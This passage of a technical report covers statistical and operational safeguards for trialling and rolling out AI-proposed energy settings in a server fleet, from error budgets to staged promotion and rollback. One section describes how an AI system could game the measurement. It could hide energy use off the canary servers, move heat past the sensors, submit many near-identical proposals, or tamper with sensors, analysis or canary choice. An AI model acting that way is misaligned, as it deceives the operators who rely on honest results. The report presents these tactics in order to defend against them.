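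where $R_t$ is the number of promotions after $t$ trials. Each trial uses up part of the budget and each promotion adds to it. After ten promotions the rates can add up to 50 percentage points, enough to allow 0.5% in each of 100 trials. With a fixed error budget, the hundredth trial would have almost nothing left.

In simulations by Robertson and colleagues, a method that divides a fixed error allowance among the tests found fewer than 20% of the real effects, whatever proportion of the tested effects were real. LORD++ found substantially more unless real effects were very rare, and kept the false discovery rate below 5%. However, when ZayxShawn tried an online method of this type on the language models, it was so strict that it sometimes missed the one real improvement.

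The standard guarantees also assume that trials are independent or related only in certain limited ways, which may not be true in a fleet. If operators reuse one comparison group for five proposals and that group happens to have unusually high energy use, all five proposals look good. *e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) says that real data usually violate these assumptions. Its method replaces $p$-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that have an expected value of at most 1 for a useless proposal, whatever happened in earlier trials. The ratio that the constructed fleet uses to watch for throughput losses is an e-value.

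*SCORE* (2026) shows the effect of this condition in simulations where results were correlated over time. All 12 methods kept the false discovery rate below 5% as long as the evidence in each test allowed for earlier results. With ordinary $p$-values that ignored the correlation, control of the rate failed completely. Drawing new groups for each trial removes the most obvious link between trials. The constructed fleet is large enough for 16 separate trials with 310 servers per group.

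### Testing the winners again

Running a second trial, on fresh data, of each proposal that passes its first is easier to explain than an error budget and can use fewer servers than one stricter trial. Suppose the operators test all 100 proposals at the 5% level, retest those that pass on new servers, and promote only those that pass twice. A useless proposal then has a 0.25% chance of promotion. To keep a good proposal's overall chance at 80%, each trial needs about 89% power, which requires 105 servers per group.

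| Method | Good proposals promoted | Useless proposals promoted | Servers used, summed over all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 15,600 |
| One trial at 0.5% | 8 | 0.45 | 29,200 |
| Two trials at 5% each | 8 | 0.2 | 23,800 |

The two-trial method uses fewer servers than the stricter single trial because only about 13 of the 100 proposals reach a second trial. The analysts must judge the second trial by itself, because if they add the first trial's data, the luck that helped a useless proposal pass the first time will help it again. A second trial can't correct a faulty measurement, because a sensor that reads too low will do so both times.

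The second trial also gives a better estimate of the savings. A proposal is more likely to pass when random variation makes it look good, so the average measured saving of the proposals that pass is too high. In the original 100 trials, the good proposals that pass have an average measured saving of 2.3% but really save 2%, while the useless ones that pass have an average measured saving of about 1.7% but save nothing. Across all 12.5 promotions, the measured saving averages 2.05% and the real saving averages 1.28%.

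If the AI system had forecast 2% for every proposal, this record would seem to confirm its forecasts almost exactly. Adding up the measured savings would overstate the total by 60%. The operators can avoid this by averaging the second-trial results of all the proposals they retest, including those that fail the second time. If they average only those that pass again, the result will still be too high, though by less.

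### Small losses that add up

If a promoted proposal reduces throughput slightly, the next trial measures its own loss from that lower level. Ten promotions that each lose the tolerated 1% leave

$$0.99^{10}=90.4\%$$

of the original throughput, even though every loss was within the limit. Wu and colleagues credit earlier research on medical prediction models by Feng and others with describing this problem, which that research calls bio-creep.

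The test promotes a change with a real throughput loss of 1% at most 5% of the time, but smaller losses pass more often. In the constructed fleet, with 310 servers per group, a change with a real loss of 0.5% would pass the throughput guardrail about a third of the time, and ten such promotions would leave 95.1% of the original throughput. An AI system searching for energy savings will tend to find changes like these, because slowing the servers is an easy way to save energy.

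The operators can prevent the decline by measuring guardrails against a fixed earlier reference. In the constructed fleet, they could keep 310 servers on the original settings, however many changes they promote elsewhere. They would compare each proposal's energy use with the incumbent's and its throughput with that of the reference servers. The total throughput loss could then be no more than 1%, apart from statistical errors. The fleet would lose about 3% of its savings because the reference servers don't receive the improvements.

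The margin now limits the total loss across the whole sequence of proposals. If earlier promotions have already reduced throughput by 0.8%, only 0.2 percentage points remain for the next proposal. Even if that proposal causes no further loss, showing with 80% power that it stays within the margin would take about 7,700 servers per group, which is more than the fleet can supply. The operators would have to recover some throughput before promoting anything else.

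The food-delivery company Meituan has used an outside model as a reference while repeatedly updating a customer-service AI. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe five rounds of training in which the company's own model learned from its mistakes. Each new version had to score at least as well as the one in use, perform acceptably in a live comparison with the outside model, GPT-5.4, and get a person's approval. The engineers kept the training cases separate from the evaluation cases.

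User satisfaction rose from 4.6 percentage points below the outside model's to 1.7 points above it. Comparing each version only with the previous one would have shown this overall change less directly. The company's rule of equal scores has no margin for statistical error, so it could have let small losses through. The live comparison with the outside model would have revealed a large accumulated loss, but the company loses that reference once it retires the outside model.

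### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar's method for self-modifying AI agents, Evidence-Governed Evolution, combines a fixed reference with an error budget. Its main parts also suit hardware trials.

The agent can use one set of data to develop a change and another to choose between versions. It then has to freeze the chosen version before anyone draws a fresh audit sample to test it. If the agent uses the audit results to revise its proposal, the new version needs another fresh sample. In a server fleet, old logs and shadow runs could supply the development data, and the canary trial would be the audit.

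The acceptance rule resembles the one for the constructed fleet, but it allows several main measures, at least one of which must improve, and it compares every guardrail with a fixed reference. A proposal must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on permissions, no matter how large its gains are.

**Calibrating the evaluator.** An automatic evaluator may be biased towards the proposal, so a second, more trusted procedure checks its scores on a separate sample. In a hardware trial, the evaluator could be the servers' built-in power sensors, and the trusted procedure could use calibrated external meters. Suppose the built-in sensors read 1.2% too low when slower fans leave the sensors warmer. A real saving of 0.8% would then look like 2%, and the operators could promote a change that falls short of their 1% minimum. Lonkar calibrates the evaluator again for each proposal, because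 each change can affect the readings differently.

All scores lie between 0 and 1. Let $\bar d$ be the proposal's average lead over the comparison setting according to the evaluator, from $n$ observations. Let $\bar w$ be the average amount by which the evaluator exaggerates that lead, from $m$ calibration observations. The method uses a pessimistic estimate of the gain,

$$L=\bar d-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/e)}{n}}-\left(\bar w+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(1/c)}{m}}\right),$$

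where $e$ and $c$ are the error rates allowed for the two samples. For example, suppose both samples have 20,000 observations and both error rates are 0.51%. If the evaluator measures a lead of 0.30 and exaggerates by 0.05, the pessimistic estimate is $0.30-0.023-0.05-0.046$, or about 0.18.

The error rates shrink with the square of the proposal's position in the sequence. They add up to a fixed budget $\alpha$, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, no pessimistic estimate is ever too high. This guarantee assumes that observations are independent and that the calibration sample represents the conditions of the audit. Servers that warm up together would violate independence.

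**Changing the reference.** A reference eventually becomes outdated, for example when the fleet gets new servers or different work. Lonkar allows a new one only after a bridge test, which compares it with the old reference on fresh data. If $\rho_k$ is the loss allowed at replacement $k$ and $\epsilon$ is the current guardrail margin, the total loss compared with the original reference can be at most

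$$\epsilon+\rho_0+\rho_1+\dots+\rho_{K-1}$$

after $K$ replacements. With a margin of 1 percentage point and three replacements that each allow 0.5 points, the limit is 2.5 points. The limit applies only if the measure and the operating conditions stay the same. Operators who replaced the reference after every promotion would get most of the slow decline back.

**Planning the samples.** Let $h_E$ and $h_b$ be the two square-root terms in the formula for $L$. If the real effect exceeds the required value by $g$, a test will very probably pass when

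$$2h_E+2h_b\le g.$$

The table gives the number of samples this requires for each measure when $g$ is 0.1, the total budget is 5% and each proposal has three tests.

| Position in the sequence | Audit observations | Calibration observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,913 | 67,651 |
| 10 | 31,650 | 126,597 |
| 100 | 46,386 | 185,543 |

These samples are impractically large for most hardware trials. A gap of 0.01 would take 100 times as many observations, or about 8.5 million for one measure in the first trial. The formula gives such large numbers because it allows for the widest possible spread of scores, while scores from real servers usually vary much less. Operators can use the frozen proposals, fresh samples, calibration and fixed reference, but calculate sample sizes from the variation in their own logs.

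Lonkar simulated 3,000 campaigns of ten proposals for each of nine combinations of sample size and evaluator bias. About half the proposals improved the main score by 0.25, and the rest lowered it by 0.10. When the evaluator's scores were 0.25 too high, the method without calibration accepted at least one harmful proposal in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful proposals by chance, so the uncalibrated method probably accepted a harmful proposal in every campaign that had one. The calibrated method accepted no harmful proposals in any of the nine combinations.

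Calibration made good proposals less likely to pass when samples were small. With 5,000 observations per sample, the calibrated method accepted 53% to 76% of good proposals, and with 20,000 it accepted all of them. The uncalibrated method also accepted no harmful proposals when the evaluator exaggerated by 0.10 or not at all, so the difference between the methods in accepting harmful proposals depends on the chosen bias.

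In another simulation, the evaluator's estimates were too high by 0.25 during the audit but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. The calibrated method then accepted a harmful proposal in all 3,000 campaigns. A similar mismatch could occur in a fleet if technicians calibrated the power sensors in a cool room and then ran the trial in a hot one.

Lonkar has not tested Evidence-Governed Evolution on a deployed agent. The simulations use random numbers with known averages and include no working AI system, canary or hardware. They support the statistical argument for calibration, but they are not evidence that the method would improve how a real fleet is run.

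### Proposals that improve only the measurement

An AI system can exploit a flawed measure without intending to deceive. If it searches many settings for the lowest energy reading, it will find some that save energy and others that only lower the reading. Trying more settings makes it more likely to find a flaw.

In a hypothetical example, background work such as making backups uses 3% of the servers' energy but doesn't count as completed work. A proposal that moves this work from the 100 canary servers to the other 9,900 would appear to save 3%. The other servers would each use only about 0.03% more energy, which nobody would notice, and the fleet as a whole would save nothing.

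Heat can also move to places the sensors don't cover. Suppose a proposal slows the airflow in an aisle where all the temperature sensors hang near the vents. The sensors could still read 24 °C while the air at the far end warms from 27 °C to 33 °C. Measuring everywhere a change could send heat or work makes both problems easier to find. Portable sensors that the AI system can't read also help, because it can't tune its proposals to their readings.

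Work on Linux schedulers gives some evidence of this kind of trade. In *MorphSched*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write schedulers for particular programs. They warn that a model told to improve one program's speed may do so by starving background tasks, so their system accepts a scheduler only if background tasks keep a required share of their normal throughput.

The main measure, which for most programs was the 99th percentile of delay, improved in all 120 tested configurations. But in 9 of the 90 configurations with published average delays, the average got worse, by up to 8.7%. Background work also fell by about 10% in tests with the web server Nginx. The main measure would have missed these side effects. The results don't prove that any scheduler gamed the measure, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues describe starvation as a risk without reporting an incident.

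The AI system should therefore have no control over the sensors, the analysis or the choice of canary. If it controlled the sensors, it could make them take readings less often and miss short temperature peaks. If it wrote the analysis, it could exclude the servers that did badly. If it chose the canary, it could fill it with lightly loaded servers. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a protected layer that proposals cannot change.

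An AI system can also exploit repeated attempts. If it submits 20 slightly different versions of a useless proposal and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) treats this kind of statistical slack as something an AI system may learn to use. The operators should treat every version as a new trial under the same error budget and limit how many the AI system can submit each month.

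The AI system needs some feedback to make better proposals, but detailed trial results also help it learn which flaws go undetected. Lonkar recommends recording whether anyone showed audit results to the system that generates the changes. The operators of the constructed fleet could give the AI system full data from the development servers but only the final outcome of each canary trial. They would then draw the next trial's servers at random, so the AI system can't tailor a proposal to particular machines.

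## Promoting in stages, and what a passed canary does not show

A proposal that passes its canary trial has saved energy on a few hundred servers for a few weeks. The operators of the constructed fleet now have to apply it to thousands more, some in conditions where nobody has tried it. If they expand it in stages, they can find many of the remaining problems while few servers are at risk, but no trial of practical length can measure very rare failures.

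### Step sizes and waiting times

The hypothetical plan below starts with a canary of 310 servers and ends with 9,690 servers on the proposal. The remaining 310 stay on the incumbent.

| Stage | Newly switched | Total on the proposal | Servers for comparison | Minimum wait | Standard error of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 310 | 310 | 310 | 14 days | 0.40 points |
| Second | 690 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 days | 0.20 points |
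| Third | 2,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30 days | 0.13 points |
| Last | 6,690 | 9,690 | 310 | 12 months | 0.29 points |

The standard errors assume that energy use varies by 5% between servers and that servers vary independently, so they would be larger if the operators switched grouped machines together. Each standard error is for a comparison of only the newly switched servers with those on the incumbent.

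This fresh measurement isn't inflated by the luck that helps some proposals pass their canaries. Suppose the canary measured a 2.8% saving, but the second stage measures 1.3%, with an interval from 0.9% to 1.7%. The second figure is the better estimate, and its interval includes savings below the 1% minimum, so the operators should not go on to the third stage.

They should also choose at random which servers switch next. If technicians start with the easiest racks, the servers still waiting will increasingly be the harder ones, and comparing them with the switched servers will become less reliable at every stage.

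The waiting time depends on the slowest physical effect that could change the decision. After a change of setting, a temperature usually approaches its new level exponentially. The share of the change still to come after time $t$ is

$$e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant, so less than 1% remains after five time constants. A chip with a time constant of one minute settles in five minutes, but a concrete floor with a time constant of ten hours needs about two days. In the second stage, the operators therefore discard two days of data and then measure for a full week, because weekends bring different work. The third stage lasts 30 days so that it includes the month-end jobs.

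Some software companies widen changes even more slowly. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gradually withdraws input data from the models that rank its advertisements. Engineers use earlier A/B tests to choose the rate, usually 1–2% a day in production, and software can pause or reverse the process if a measure crosses its limit. Gradual removal prevented 50–55% of the performance loss that sudden removal caused, because the models keep training on new data and adapt. A chip doesn't adapt to hotter air this way, so widening a hardware setting slowly mainly gives operators time to measure, although a cooling controller that learns from its own data may benefit too.

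### Hardware types, seasons and the servers left behind

A random canary represents common hardware types well but may include too few servers of a rare type to test it. If the constructed fleet includes 200 servers of an unusual model, a random canary of 310 will contain about six of them. Even if none of those six shuts down, as many as 39% of that model, or 79 servers, could still shut down, at 95% confidence. The operators should give that model its own trial or leave it on the incumbent.

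An average can also hide poor results on one type of server. Suppose the newer 60% of servers save 3% and the older 40% use 0.5% more energy. The average saving is 1.6%, which may pass the test, but promoting the change only on newer servers would save 1.8% of the fleet's energy and avoid the extra heat from the older ones. If the operators notice this pattern only in the results, they should check it with fresh data from the next stage, because one type will look worst by chance even if the change affects all types equally.

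Seasons are harder to cover, since waiting a year at every stage would be impractical. It is better to promote the setting only for conditions in which it has already been tested. If the servers' inlet air never exceeded 25 °C during a spring trial, the operators could apply the 35% fan minimum up to 25 °C and restore 45% above it. In summer, they can try the lower minimum on a small canary in hotter air. The frozen proposal should include the switch at 25 °C from the start, with a gap between the temperatures at which the minimum rises and falls so that the fans don't keep switching back and forth.

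The 310 servers that stay on the incumbent give the operators a comparison in every season. These servers have to be a random selection and receive the same repairs, software updates and work as the rest. The operators can then estimate the saving to within about 0.6 percentage points and see whether it shrinks as filters clog or the workload changes.

This group is less useful for detecting wear. Suppose 4% of servers normally fail each year, or about 12 of the 310. If the proposal doubled the failure rate everywhere else, a year of records would be enough to detect it a little under 80% of the time. For a 20% increase, the chance of detection would be only about one in six, even though the increase would mean about 78 more failed servers a year.

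### Effects that appear only at scale

Suppose a different proposal raises the servers' clock speed, so that each draws 30 watts more. Under the incumbent, each server draws 540 watts in the busiest hour, and the whole fleet draws 5.4 megawatts. The main feeder, which supplies the fleet through one breaker, can carry 5.5 megawatts.

| Servers on the proposal | Load on the feeder in the busiest hour | Share of its limit |
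|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.400 MW | 98.2% |
| 310 | 5.409 MW | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 5.430 MW | 98.7% |
| 3,000 | 5.490 MW | 99.8% |
| 9,690 | 5.691 MW | 103.5% |

Each switched server draws the same extra 30 watts at every stage, so comparing groups of servers does not reveal the coming overload. The first three stages pass, and the fourth overloads the feeder. After the canary, the operators can predict this by dividing the feeder's spare 100 kilowatts by 30 watts, which gives room for about 3,300 switched servers.

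Smaller feeders can overload sooner if the switched servers sit together. In the busiest hour, a row of 400 servers draws 216 kilowatts. If its feeder can carry 220, only 133 of those servers can switch to the new setting before the feeder reaches its limit. A canary spread evenly over 25 rows puts about 12 in each, far below that number. For a change that adds no electrical load, such as slower fans, one complete row is worth switching early because the air around it will warm almost as much as it would after full promotion, even though the row holds only 4% of the fleet.

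Real power systems are designed with little spare capacity. *Dynamo*, by Wu, Deng and colleagues, describes Facebook data centres where a main switchboard supplies 2.5 megawatts to as many as four smaller boards, which together could draw 5 megawatts. The company relies on the smaller boards not all peaking at once. Breakers at the higher levels also tolerate less overload. A row's breaker can carry a 10% overload for about 17 minutes, while a main switchboard can trip within two minutes at about 5%. A small canary barely changes the load on the main switchboard, so it does not test the breaker that tolerates the least overload.

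Timing matters as much as the average. In the same data centres, the largest swings in power within a minute were about 32% of the average for a rack but only 3% for a main switchboard, because servers rarely surge together. If each constructed server's power fluctuates independently with a standard deviation of 40 watts, the fleet's total fluctuates by only

$$40\sqrt{10{,}000}=4{,}000\text{ watts}.$$

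If a new control rule makes every server react to the same sensor at the same moment, the power fluctuation becomes 400 kilowatts. With 310 servers, it would be about 12 kilowatts, which is easy to miss on a 5.5-megawatt feeder.

Other servers can also hide a canary's problems by taking over its work. When Facebook's system capped the power of some rows, once during a planned load test and once during an emergency, Wu and colleagues saw almost no loss of performance, partly because the company's software sent less traffic to the slower servers. After full promotion, there are no uncapped servers to take that traffic. To imitate that case, the engineers capped three web servers and compared them with three others. Performance fell slowly until the cap cut power by 20%, then fell faster. This was the right case to test, though six servers are too few for a precise estimate.

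If full promotion warms the whole room, the 310 servers on the incumbent warm up too, so a comparison with them won't reveal all the harm. The operators should therefore also watch the totals, such as the feeder's load and the cooling plant's electricity use, and write down before each stage what they expect those totals to be.

### What no failures can prove

Suppose none of the 310 canary servers fails during a 72-hour trial. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per machine-hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ machine-hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

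$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a trial has no failures in $n$ machine-hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. This trial lasted $310\times72=22{,}320$ machine-hours, so the bound is about 1.3 failures per 10,000 machine-hours. The whole fleet runs for 240,000 machine-hours a day, so a canary with no failures is compatible with about 32 failures a day across the fleet, when the normal number in this example is about one. Extending the trial to 14 days lowers the bound to about 7 a day.

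The rule also gives a reason to widen in small steps. If the operators went straight from the clean 72-hour canary to 9,690 more servers, the upper bound would be about 94 failures in the next 72 hours. With a second stage of 690 servers, the upper bound is about 7, and the operators would notice the problem after far fewer failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) put the limit more starkly in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone has no other information about a system's failure rate and sees it run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours without failing is

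$$\frac{n}{n+t}.$$

The chance of another $n$ hours without a failure caused by the change is one half. The constructed fleet accumulates 22,320 machine-hours in about 2 hours and 14 minutes. By this reasoning, after a clean canary, the fully promoted fleet has only an even chance of running that long without such a failure.

The formula assumes that operators know nothing beforehand, but they usually know something about their equipment. Littlewood and Strigini argue, however, that a short test adds little to such knowledge. Anyone who claims an extremely low failure rate after a short test must have been nearly convinced of it before the test began. An AI system's confidence that a setting is safe can't make up for the missing evidence, because the trial is too short to check whether that confidence is justified.

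In the same year, Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about systems such as aircraft controls that should fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure. The whole constructed fleet would need 34 years to run that many hours, and a single cooling plant would need about 340,000. They also concluded that models that extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and repair faults need far too much testing.

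They also rejected the popular shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. If two safeguards each fail once in 10,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. But testing for independence at such low rates takes about as much data as testing the failure rate directly.

Other evidence has to cover the failures that a trial can't measure. The bounds check keeps the setting within a range that engineers have reason to consider safe. Physical protection limits the damage if they are wrong, and technicians can test it without waiting for hundreds of natural overheating events. They can heat servers on a bench and see whether they shut down at 95 °C. After 300 successful shutdowns, the rule of three bounds the chance of a failed shutdown at about 1%. If overheating really happened 32 times a day, at most one server would then fail to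 shut down about every three days.

That multiplication again assumes that the failures are independent. If the fan controller and the emergency shutdown both read the same temperature sensor, one faulty sensor can cause the overheating and also prevent the shutdown. The emergency shutdown should have its own sensor, and the AI system should not be able to change the shutdown's limits.

Protection made a promotion possible at Facebook. In tests on a cluster of several thousand servers, letting processors run above their normal speed raised performance by about 13% and power use by about 20%. The cluster had no planned margin for the extra power, but the company switched the feature on for every server because separate controllers read each server's power every three seconds and lowered it when the total approached a breaker's limit. In one 24-hour period, the controllers did this seven times,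 slowing 600 to 900 servers each time. Wu and colleagues credit the system with preventing 18 potential outages in six months. During one of these, recovery from an earlier fault pushed a switchboard to 1.3 times its normal daily peak. A two-week canary would probably never have included that load.

**Wear.** Protection that acts at 95 °C does nothing about chips that run slightly too hot for years. Manufacturers estimate that effect by running components at much higher temperatures. For many chemical and electrical kinds of damage, the speed-up between absolute temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$ is approximately

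$$A=\exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}\right)\right],$$

where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $E_a$, the activation energy, describes how strongly the damage depends on heat. With an assumed value of 0.7 electronvolts, an hour at 125 °C causes as much wear as about 19 hours at 75 °C, so a six-week test represents a little over two years of use.

The constructed trial's temperature guardrail permits a rise of up to 5 °C. By the same formula, a rise from 70 °C to 75 °C would speed up this kind of wear by about 40%, which the operators should know before they promote. That figure is still a prediction, since different kinds of damage have different activation energies. Repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints in a way the formula doesn't describe, so that damage needs a separate test.

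### Changes that went everywhere at once

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new detection rules that crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), one type of rule had 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules received only 20 values. In the company's tests and first several releases, the rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules required that value, so the program read past the end of its data and crashed the computer.

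The new rules had passed an automatic check, but the check also assumed that the program would receive 21 values. A bounds check for hardware can fail in the same way if the people who wrote it are wrong about the equipment. The earlier successful releases were weak evidence too, because none of them had used the faulty part.

A staged release would very probably have caught this fault, because affected computers crashed at the next system event that the rule examined. The first small group would have crashed while the rest were still running the old rules. CrowdStrike concluded that every such release should be staged. Each release now starts with a canary and widens through successive groups of customers, with a waiting period at each one.

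Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had two outages in late 2025 in which it staged only part of a change. On November 18, its engineers were gradually updating the permissions on a database that produced a file every five minutes for a system that detects automated visitors. Cloudflare sent each new file to its entire network at once (Cloudflare, 2025). The new permissions caused duplicate entries that doubled the file's size, which put it over a fixed limit and made the software that routes traffic fail. Restoring most traffic took about three hours.

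At first, good and bad files alternated because only some of the database's machines had the new permissions. The network recovered and then failed again, which led the engineers to suspect an attack. A single staged file might well have been a good one, so each new file needed its own staged release. An AI-written control rule that calculates new fan speeds every minute has the same problem. A staged release of the rule doesn't test every value it will later produce, so the bounds check has to keep running after promotion.

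On December 5, Cloudflare was gradually raising a memory limit when engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new value. They switched the tool off through a different system, which applied the change everywhere within seconds. Switching it off triggered a fault that had been in the code for years, and for about 25 minutes the fault affected customers who accounted for 28% of the company's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). People running a hardware trial make similar small changes when they silence an alarm or recalibrate a sensor to let a promotion go ahead, and those changes need to be made in stages too.

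Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it now releases configuration changes in steps, monitors them, and reverses them automatically. It expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is the company's own judgement, but it is plausible for a fault that appears within minutes. Stages lasting minutes would not have caught a fault that takes a month of heat to develop.

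For one of its systems, the company starts with customers on its free plan and updates the most critical groups more slowly. Hardware operators can likewise start with their least important servers to limit the harm from a bad change. Those servers may be lightly loaded, however, so a trial on them can check for serious faults but gives a poor estimate of the saving.

### Who may promote

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from seven countries. It covers computer systems that control physical processes, and recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop and keeping a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such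 systems.

This guidance is for critical infrastructure. It doesn't ban automatic control, but it also doesn't list the changes that software may approve. A reasonable reading is that a language model may propose a setting, but separate software and people should decide whether to apply it. Bilal and colleagues similarly distinguish permission to draft a change from permission to carry it out, and they require checks that an AI agent can't bypass.

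Chemical plants have had formal rules for changes for much longer. *Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, quotes the federal rule for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Before any change, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, how long it will last, who must authorise it, how it will affect safety and health, and any changes to operating procedures. Washington State's version, *Management of change* in the Washington Administrative Code, also requires employers to inform and train the affected workers. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asks employers to record safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature and pressure, and the consequences of going outside them.

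The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which the regulation's text on omb.report defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new fan of the same specification is therefore exempt, but a lower fan minimum would count as a change to how the equipment runs. The rule doesn't apply to most server halls, though it may apply to a large refrigeration plant that uses ammonia. The rule's questions are useful even where it doesn't apply. The constructed trial record already covers most of them, but it has no instructions for the night shift if a server with slower fans raises an alarm.

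Automatic promotion is defensible when operators can undo the change quickly, its settings lie within a range the fleet has used before, and independent protection limits the worst outcome. The table applies these conditions to the constructed fleet.

| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Move from 690 to 2,000 more servers of types already tested | Software | The rule is fixed and the earlier stage provides direct evidence |
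| Fill a shared feeder or cooling zone for the first time | A person | The canary couldn't show the combined load |
| Run chips hotter for years | A person | The trial can't measure wear |
| Change the setting of the only cooling plant | A person | A fault would reach every server |
| Change an abort limit, a sensor or the fallback controller | A person, after a separate review | Every other decision relies on them |
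| Stop a trial or a promotion | Software or any operator on duty | Delay can only add to the harm |

The hypothetical proposal lets chips run hotter, so a named engineer has to approve it before the last stage, even if software handled the earlier ones.

Approval helps only if the engineer can realistically refuse. CISA warns that people who rely too much on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it, and that false alarms distract them. An engineer who receives 50 passed proposals a month, each with a green tick and a predicted saving, will soon approve them all. The approval request should instead give the calculated load on each feeder, the highest air temperature at which the setting has been tested, the hardware types still untested and the expected effect on wear. The engineer may know things about these that the trial could not measure.

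## Rolling hardware back safely

After a person or a program stops a trial, someone still has to return the equipment to a safe condition. In the constructed fleet, writing the old fan minimum back to a server takes about a second, but the chips stay hot for minutes and the room for hours, and any wear is permanent. Operators therefore need to know before a trial which effects they can undo and how fast.

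### What a rollback can undo

| When operators can undo it | Constructed example | What remains after they restore the setting |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A lower power cap slows a server | Nothing, apart from the work already delayed |
| After a delay | Cooling water runs at 14 °C instead of 12 °C | Warm water, until the chillers remove the extra heat |
| Only at a cost | The company installs new servers in the power that lower caps released | Too many servers for the old cap |
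| Never | Wear, work lost when a breaker trips, a spoiled batch of glass | The whole loss |

The delay can depend on the weather. The constructed plant's water holds about 580 kilowatt-hours more heat at 14 °C than at 12 °C. If the chillers can remove 500 kilowatts beyond the servers' own heat, cooling the water back to 12 °C takes about 70 minutes. On a hot afternoon with only 100 kilowatts to spare, it takes almost six hours.

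Some changes become hard to undo because people build on them. The lower cap frees 500 kilowatts of reserved power, enough for about 800 more servers. Once the company installs them, restoring the 650-watt cap would require 7.02 megawatts of reserved power, but the site has only 6.5. The operators should not use the freed power until the change has passed the last stage of promotion.

Wear is harder to notice than a tripped breaker. At the rate estimated earlier, running chips 5 °C hotter for a 14-day trial ages them by the equivalent of five or six extra days. A rollback prevents further added wear but doesn't reverse what has already occurred.

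It helps to label each change's risk and reversibility before making it. *Spike-Killer* (Zeng and Yang, 2026) describes a procedure that does this, in which a language model helps find out why a game stutters on one Windows laptop. Zeng and Yang left the removal of remote-control drivers out of their planned comparison because they didn't trust the restoration. In a hardware trial, a change with permanent effects needs a person's approval and the smallest useful canary.

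The order of the steps in a rollback matters too. The constructed proposal lowers both the fan minimum and the cap, so a rollback raises both. If the cap goes up first, chips that are already hot can draw more power before the fans speed up.

Restoring the fans and the cap at once also risks overloading the fleet's main feeder. The faster fans and higher cap add 20 watts per server immediately, while the 10 watts of extra leakage disappear only as the chips cool. For a few minutes after a rollback of all 9,690 servers, each therefore draws 10 watts more than it normally would under the incumbent. In the busiest hour, this would bring the load to 5.497 megawatts, just below the feeder's limit of 5.5. Restoring the fans first and the cap a few minutes later keeps the peak at about 5.46 megawatts.

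### Enough time to act

A rollback prevents harm only if it finishes before the harm begins:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{command}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{harm}}.$$

Suppose the inlet air in the constructed fleet is at 24 °C and rising by 0.5 °C a minute, so the operators have six minutes before it reaches the limit of 27 °C. Their monitor takes two minutes to detect the rise, the command takes one minute to reach the servers, and the air takes two more to stop warming, which leaves one minute to spare.

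This margin is easily lost. At 0.6 °C a minute, the air reaches the limit in exactly five minutes. If the trial starts at 25 °C instead of 24 °C, the operators have only four minutes, so a rollback comes too late. A sensor that lags by one minute also uses up the spare minute, because it reads half a degree too low during a steady rise.

Sending the command can also take longer when there are more servers. If the management software updates 20 servers a second, it restores a canary of 310 servers in about 16 seconds but needs about eight minutes for 9,690. A rollback that worked in the canary could then fail after promotion. The operators would need a command that reaches all servers at once, or a way for each server to revert by itself.

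*GridPilot* (Constantinescu and Atienza, 2026) measured the same stages in a much faster system, which reduces the power draw of graphics processors when demand on the electricity grid must suddenly fall. The strictest European grid service allows 700 milliseconds for this.

| Stage | Warming air (constructed) | GridPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem or receive the request | 2 minutes | About 1 millisecond |
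| Choose and send the command | 1 minute | About 5 milliseconds |
| Equipment responds | 2 minutes | About 90 milliseconds |
| Total | 5 minutes | 97 milliseconds (median) |
| Time available | 6 minutes | 700 milliseconds |

The slowest of 90 trials took 101 milliseconds. The speed comes from a separate program of fewer than 400 lines, which runs on its own processor core and looks up the new power limit in a table prepared in advance. When requests went through the main control software instead, the median response was similar, but the slowest 1% took more than 250 milliseconds, partly because the software sometimes paused to free memory. Rollback plans should be based on slow times like these, because a rollback that is fast on average can still sometimes be too late.

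The tests used only three graphics processors and measured power, which falls much sooner than temperature. Constantinescu and Atienza attribute about 90 milliseconds to the power settling at its new level, but a separate test of the same control loop gave 18 to 29 milliseconds. Some of the delay may therefore come from another part of the system.

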